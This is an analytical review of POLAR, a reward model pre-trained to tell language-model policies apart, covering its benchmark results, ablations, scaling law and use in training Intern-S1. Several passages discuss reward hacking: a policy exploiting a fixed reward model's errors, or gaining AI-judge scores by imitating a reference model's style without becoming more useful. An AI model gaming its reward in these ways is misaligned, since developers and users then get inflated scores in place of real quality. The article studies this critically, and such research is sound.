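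Fine-tuning also has to teach a skill that pre-training doesn't directly cover. During PPO, every answer comes from the policy being trained, so the reward model must rank answers by one policy instead of telling two policies apart. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, found a large performance gap between these tasks. They trained a small discriminator to distinguish GPT-5.1's answers from those of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model. Given one answer from each, it would score the GPT-5.1 answer higher about 83% of the time when the answers were written for adults and 91% when they were written for children. But when they used it to choose the best of 16 answers by GPT-OSS-20B, its choices beat random ones only 58% of the time, excluding ties. Part of the reason may be that the 16 answers were often similar.

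In the main text, Dou and colleagues write that they trained POLAR on rankings of three answers from the same policy, which would give it direct practice at comparing such answers. The appendix describes a different procedure. For prompts from public datasets, they kept the two existing answers and generated a third with GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3. For real users' questions, they used a wider selection of models. Many of the comparisons must therefore have been between answers by different models, so POLAR may have learned to recognise a strong model's style as well as to judge the answers themselves.

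### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Published scores for one question show how POLAR-7B weighs correctness against similarity to the reference. The question is how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Dou and colleagues used a one-line reference saying that there are three. InternLM's code repository has a longer reference that also spells out the letters. Some candidate answers are worded slightly differently in the two sources.

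| Candidate | Score with one-line reference | Score with spelled-out reference |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 0.690 | 0.055 |
| One line, says 3 | −1.341 (a paraphrase) | −6.707 |
| Spells out the letters, says 3 | −6.476 | −2.006 |
| Spells out the letters, counts 2 but concludes 3 | −9.289 | −7.105 |
| Spells out the letters, counts 3 but concludes 2 | −9.562 | −7.133 |
| Spells out the letters, says 2 | −10.937 | −8.469 |
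| One line, says 2 | −9.523 | −10.820 |

POLAR is sensitive to correctness. Changing the 3 to a 2 in a copy of the one-line reference lowers the score from 0.690 to −9.523. With either reference, every candidate that concludes 3 scores above every candidate that concludes 2, though sometimes by a small margin.

The score also depends heavily on the form of the answer. With the one-line reference, the correct answer that spells out the letters scores 5.1 points below the short paraphrase. With the spelled-out reference, the order reverses, and the short correct answer falls to −6.707, only 0.4 points above an answer that miscounts the letters and then states the right total. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a 60% preference for the short correct answer.

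The log ratio explains both patterns. A policy that has just given a correct one-line answer will probably give another one-line answer with the same number. By the same logic, a wrong reference should lead POLAR to score wrong answers higher, although neither set of examples tests this.

The scores for exact copies also vary. When the reference answer to a question about China's capital is "Beijing", the answer "Beijing" scores −0.570 and "Shanghai" scores −11.030. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with other scores for the same prompt and reference.

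An example with no single right answer suggests that POLAR does more than count shared words. The task is to summarise the first *Dune* novel in one short, witty sentence, and the reference is a joke about a royal teenager, sandworms and deadly politics. A completely different joke about a young noble scores −6.918, less than a point above a near copy of the reference that wrongly mentions magic and dark wizards (−7.711). An exact copy scores more than seven points higher than the different joke. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* treats POLAR-7B as "a metric for textual similarity", which fairly describes part of what it measures.

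### An earlier discriminator that kept learning

The idea of using a discriminator as a reward is older than POLAR. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), Ho and Ermon trained simulated robots to imitate an expert, using a method known as GAIL. It alternates between two steps:

1. Train the discriminator to distinguish the policy's actions from the expert's.
2. Train the policy to produce actions that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's.

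If the policy behaves exactly like the expert, the discriminator can't tell them apart better than chance, and its feedback no longer changes the policy. On most of the nine control tasks, the trained policies reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, they matched the expert, while policies trained only to copy the expert's recorded actions reached at most 60%.

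Dou and colleagues say POLAR differs from GAIL because it is pre-trained at large scale and doesn't need expert demonstrations. The pre-training is a real difference, since a GAIL discriminator learns one task from scratch, while one POLAR model can score answers to many kinds of prompt. But POLAR does without demonstrations only during pre-training, because each reference answer used in reinforcement learning is itself a demonstration.

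The most important practical difference is that POLAR stays fixed while the policy changes, whereas Wiliński and colleagues retrain their discriminator as the policy improves. They warn that a discriminator trained only against the initial policy can keep rewarding features that no longer separate the policy's answers from the demonstrations. For example, if the demonstrations are longer than the policy's first answers, the discriminator may learn to reward length and keep doing so after the policy's answers have become just as long. Starting from a small Qwen model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations, their method raised the win rate against the original model from 79% to 86%.

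POLAR should be harder to exploit than a discriminator trained against a single policy, because it was trained on text from 184 policies and compares each answer with a reference for the same prompt. But none of those policies had been trained to maximize POLAR's reward. If PPO finds a kind of answer that POLAR scores too highly, POLAR can't correct itself, and only the KL penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the error.

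## Does POLAR improve the models trained with it?

In experiments by POLAR's developers, Dou and colleagues, all four policies trained with POLAR improved more than copies trained with conventional reward models, one of which was ten times POLAR's size. It's harder to say how much of that advantage is due to pre-training and how much to the reference answers and fine-tuning data.

### Predicting human rankings

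The team first tested whether POLAR ranks answers as people do, using 3,162 questions from the RMB benchmark and a set of real users' questions. Each question has several ranked answers. POLAR is given the best answer as a reference and must score the second-best above the third-best. Unlike the five competing reward models, POLAR had been fine-tuned on this exact task.

POLAR-7B scored 81.0% on STEM questions and 85.5% on creative writing. Dou and colleagues report 54.8% and 57.9% for the best competitors, which overstates POLAR-7B's lead, at least on STEM. They say they tested each competitor with and without the reference in its prompt and reported the better result, but their appendix lists InternLM2-Reward-20B at 60.7% on STEM with the reference. They may have chosen the better setting by overall average instead of by category. The corrected lead on STEM is about 20 points, which is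 still large.

POLAR-1.8B's overall lead is much smaller. It averaged 74.0%, against 72.4% for Skywork-Reward-27B, which did slightly better on harmlessness (75.9% to 74.2%). A plain mean of the 12 categories would put POLAR-1.8B much further ahead, at 74.8% to 66.5%, so the published averages seem to be weighted by the number of questions, and POLAR's biggest leads seem to be in small categories.

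The percentages suggest how small the test sets are. The reward models' STEM scores all correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 84, and nearly all their reasoning scores to a whole number out of 13. Multiples of 84 and 13 would fit too, so these sizes are only an inference. If they're right, POLAR-7B got 68 STEM questions right and the competitor that scored 54.8% got 46, a difference too large to be luck. On reasoning, POLAR's 69.2% would be nine correct answers and Skywork's 53.9% would be seven, a difference so small that it is almost no evidence that POLAR is better.

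Dou and colleagues also compared POLAR with a simple measure of similarity. They scored each answer by how close it was to the reference according to OpenAI's best text-embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. This method got 65.5%, well below the fine-tuned POLAR-1.8B. With pre-training alone, however, POLAR-1.8B got 66.3%, about the same as the similarity measure.

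### Training four policies

For the reinforcement learning experiments, the team collected 1.25 million prompts and had leading models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write a reference answer for each. No human annotators took part. The team trained each policy with PPO for one pass through the prompts, which took about two days on 32 GPUs for the smaller policies. The table shows average scores on 20 benchmarks, over several random seeds.

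| Policy | Before | InternLM2-Reward-20B | Skywork-Reward-27B | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 58.09 | 58.34 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 47.70 | 49.44 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 56.15 | 57.84 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 65.25 | 66.64 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

Even POLAR-1.8B beat every competing reward model on every policy model trained. Llama improved the most, gaining nearly 9 points on average with POLAR-7B. But about 59% of that gain comes from three chat benchmarks with AI judges: AlpacaEval (23.7 to 72.3), WildBench (−0.9 to 37.1) and Arena-Hard (42.3 to 62.0). A policy model that learns to write more like GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 could score higher with an AI judge without giving more useful answers.

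The gains in coding and maths are smaller but harder to explain by style, since these benchmarks run the code and check maths answers against known results. POLAR-7B raised both averages for all four policies, by 1 to 5 points. Conventional reward models often lowered them. For example, InternLM2-Reward-20B lowered Llama's coding average from 70.7 to 58.6. POLAR-7B also lowered some scores, such as Llama's on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, which fell by 10 points.

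POLAR also did well with Llama and Qwen models, even though they don't share its starting model. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, that kind of mismatch hurt PPO results. The reward model's starting point may matter less for POLAR because it compares answers against a reference.

InternLM later published results for Qwen3-8B, which is newer than any of the models that generated POLAR's pre-training text. After training with POLAR on a public dataset, Qwen3-8B improved on all 18 benchmarks listed. Its score rose from 58.4 to 72.1 on WildBench and from 83.7 to 93.0 on the coding test MBPP, but only from 67.5 to 68.7 on the 2025 AIME maths competition. This suggests that POLAR can handle an unfamiliar policy. However, InternLM lists no results for another reward model or for SFT on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to POLAR.

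InternLM also says POLAR is "significantly reducing reward hacking", but Dou and colleagues didn't measure this. A direct test would track the POLAR score and an independent measure of quality through a long training run, and look for a point where the score keeps rising but quality doesn't. Rising maths and coding results are encouraging, but they only show that hacking didn't ruin those skills.

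### Is it just the reference answers?

A conventional reward model has to score a maths solution without a reference, while POLAR can compare it with a solution by o1 or DeepSeek-R1. If the reference is correct, that's close to having the answer key, and the policy benefits from the stronger model's work. So the table above compares training with and without help from stronger models, as well as different reward models.

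Dou and colleagues offer two replies. First, they gave the competitors the references too, in a prompt that called them the "desired output". This usually made the competitors perform worse. On the preference test, InternLM2-Reward-20B fell from 66.7% to 64.5% and Skywork-Reward-27B from 72.4% to 70.6%, and in PPO the competitors consistently did better without references. But nobody had trained these models to use a reference. The result shows that adding one to the prompt doesn't work, but not that a conventional reward model couldn't learn to use it.

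Their other reply is more convincing. They took the same prompts and references and trained policies to imitate the references directly, with ordinary SFT.

| Policy | Before | SFT on the references | PPO with POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 56.44 | 63.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 54.66 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 65.82 | 70.47 |

SFT on the references barely helped the two smaller policies, so the references alone can't explain the gains from POLAR. But SFT may have been a weak baseline. Qwen2.5-7B's WildBench score fell from 24.3 to 2.8 after SFT, which looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of what a policy can learn from the references. The paper gives settings for the PPO runs but not the SFT runs, and it reports no SFT result for Llama, the policy that gained most from POLAR.

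A more basic limit is that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of POLAR's pre-training. In SFT a policy copies someone else's answers, while in PPO it tries its own and learns which are better. PPO might therefore do better with any reward model that makes sensible use of a reference. Measuring what the pre-training adds would require a reward model that is given the references but was trained without the pre-training.

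### What pre-training adds

The team built that reward model and an ordinary one that isn't given references. Both started from InternLM2.5 models and were trained on the same 150,000 human-ranked examples as POLAR. The team then used each to train InternLM3-8B. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on the preference test and the average score on the 20 benchmarks of the policy trained with it.

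| Reward model | Accuracy, 1.8B | Accuracy, 7B | Policy score, 1.8B | Policy score, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 56.49 | 56.49 |
| Ordinary, same labels | 63.3% | 70.8% | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| References added | 72.6% | 76.5% | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Pre-training added (POLAR) | 74.0% | 76.3% | 62.60 | 63.18 |

On the preference test, nearly all of POLAR's advantage over an ordinary reward model comes from the references. Pre-training added 1.4 points at 1.8B and nothing at 7B. References also account for most of the gain in the headline STEM result. The ordinary 7B model scored 54.8%, compared with 77.4% after adding references and 81.0% after adding pre-training as well.

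The results differ for reinforcement learning. With the 7B reward model, the policy gained 6.69 points in total, of which 3.24 came from the ordinary reward model, 1.03 from adding references and 2.42 from adding pre-training. With the 1.8B reward model, the corresponding gains were 1.11, 1.85 and 3.15. Pre-training therefore accounts for about a third of the total gain with the larger reward model and about half with the smaller one.

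Pre-training helped POLAR much more when it was used to train other models than on the preference test. This is possible because two reward models with equal accuracy aren't necessarily interchangeable. Kakade and Zhang (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained two small scoring layers for images and text on separate halves of one dataset. The two scored the same on one benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. A policy in training also produces many answers that a fixed test set doesn't contain, and pre-training exposed POLAR to a much wider range of text than 150,000 labelled examples could.

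The best evidence that pre-training helps is a comparison across sizes. POLAR-1.8B produced a better policy (62.60) than the 7B reward model that had references but no pre-training (60.76). Both models had references and labels, so those alone can't easily explain the difference.

But in the 7B result, about 82% of the gain from pre-training came from four of the 20 benchmarks, all of which use AI judges: WildBench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and FoFo, a test of following complicated formats. Coding rose by only 0.6 points, general reasoning by 0.4 and maths by 1.4. Pre-training teaches a reward model to recognise who wrote a text, which should help it pull a policy towards the reference author's style. The results fit that being most of the effect, but they also fit a real improvement in open-ended answers, which few of the other benchmarks measure.

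The scores also fluctuate. At 7B, adding references lowered the WildBench score from 35.5 to 28.1, and adding pre-training raised it to 39.8, so more than half of pre-training's apparent gain on WildBench only recovered the earlier loss. FoFo scores followed the same pattern. Dou and colleagues averaged over seeds but don't report the spread, so it's hard to know whether the 1.03-point gain from references is real. The 2.42-point gain from pre-training is more likely to be real, particularly since the result at 1.8B was similar.

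The choice of policy may also have helped POLAR. All these runs trained InternLM3-8B, and many of the models that generated the pre-training text were checkpoints of its base model. Repeating the ablation on Llama, where POLAR-7B had its largest lead, would be more informative.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the policy-discrimination objective from that of extra training. POLAR-7B trained on 3.6 trillion more tokens than the reward models it was compared with. The same amount of ordinary next-word prediction might have helped too, but the team didn't test that.

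### Does POLAR need fewer labels?

The ablation is a better guide here than Dou and colleagues' table of label counts, because the table's figure for Skywork-Reward-8B is doubtful. An ordinary 7B reward model, trained on POLAR's 150,000 labelled examples without references or pre-training, produced an InternLM3-8B policy that scored 59.73, compared with 58.09 for the policy trained with InternLM2-Reward-20B, which had 2.4 million pairs. Newer labels and a newer base model seem to have made up for the smaller quantity of data.

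So the small number of labels can't by itself be credited to pre-training. Testing whether pre-training replaces labels would take runs with, say, 10,000, 50,000 and 150,000 labels, each with and without pre-training. If it does, its advantage should be largest in the runs with the fewest labels.

### Would a larger POLAR be better?

Dou and colleagues think so, and base this on a scaling law. They pre-trained five reward models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters, on up to 54 billion tokens, and measured how well each could match unseen texts by the same policy. The validation loss L fell smoothly with the number of parameters N:

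$$L = 0.9 \cdot N^{-0.0425}$$

Using ten times as many parameters multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.0425), or 0.907, a cut of about 9%. A similar formula for compute has an exponent of −0.0342, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 8%. If N is the raw parameter count, the parameter formula gives a loss of 0.42 at 50 million parameters and 0.37 at 1 billion, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

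The curve fits very well (R² is about 0.99), but it stops at 1 billion parameters. POLAR-7B is seven times larger and had over 60 times as much pre-training data. The curve also only describes how well a reward model distinguishes between policies. Dou and colleagues don't show that training with a lower-loss reward model produces a better policy.

The limited evidence on that point is mixed. POLAR-7B produced better policies than POLAR-1.8B in all four cases, by 3.6 points on Llama, 1.9 on Qwen2.5-32B and about 0.6 on the other two. But in the ablation on InternLM3-8B, going from 1.8B to 7B helped more without pre-training (1.31 points) than with it (0.58). Pre-training therefore contributed less at 7B than at 1.8B, even though the 7B model had nearly four times as much of it. One policy isn't enough to establish a trend, but this is the opposite of what one would hope for from the scaling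 law.

### The cost of references

The POLAR paper lists the need for references as a limitation, because producing and checking them takes substantial resources. A single reference can also be a poor guide when a question has many good answers. The paper suggests using several references per prompt to make the reward less variable.

The POLAR team has also tried borrowing references from other prompts with a similar line of reasoning, and says that POLAR could still give correct answers higher scores. If this holds up, a developer could reuse a small library of worked examples instead of paying for an answer to every prompt. But the team describes the work as preliminary and gives no numbers. It's also unclear how this would work outside problems with a definite method. A solved equation might help in judging another equation, but it's less obvious how a good poem about autumn would help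 in judging a poem about trains.

### Use in Intern-S1 and after

The largest known use of POLAR is in Intern-S1, the laboratory's scientific model from August 2025. The model has 241 billion parameters, with 28 billion active for each token. *Intern-S1* describes reinforcement learning on more than 1,000 kinds of task at once, with a system called Mixture-of-Rewards. This system uses POLAR-7B, the answer checkers and feedback from simulated environments.

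Unlike in the PPO experiments, the policy in this run generated eight answers to each prompt. Training made it imitate the answers that did better than expected and lowered the probability of the rest. In open-ended conversations the policy also reasoned before it answered, but POLAR saw only the final answer. That makes sense because POLAR compares texts, and two good answers can follow very different trains of thought.

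The team trusted POLAR-7B enough to use it in an expensive training run for Intern-S1, a model over 30 times its size, but this doesn't show how much POLAR contributed. The report's reinforcement learning experiments cover filtering data and keeping the policy's answers varied, but don't swap one reward for another. Its benchmarks mostly test reasoning and science, where most of the improvement would have come from the checkable rewards. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, Intern-S1 scored 86.7, against 85.0 for the Qwen3 model it was built from, but it was trained separately for that skill with checkable rewards.

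It's unclear whether POLAR had a role in the laboratory's newer flagship models. 赵's *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区* (2026), a news article on six model releases, reports that Intern-S2 and Atria Dawn Preview reached China's national supercomputing platform in September 2026. It highlights Atria Dawn's "verifiable experience pipeline" but doesn't mention reward models.

Dou and colleagues published the POLAR paper in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, so it passed peer review. As of early December 2026, there is no known independent replication of its results or detailed published critique. This may be partly because the standard leaderboards don't supply the reference answers that POLAR needs. On RewardBench 2, using the right answer as the reference would reveal which response is correct, so a tester would first have to write a new reference for every question.
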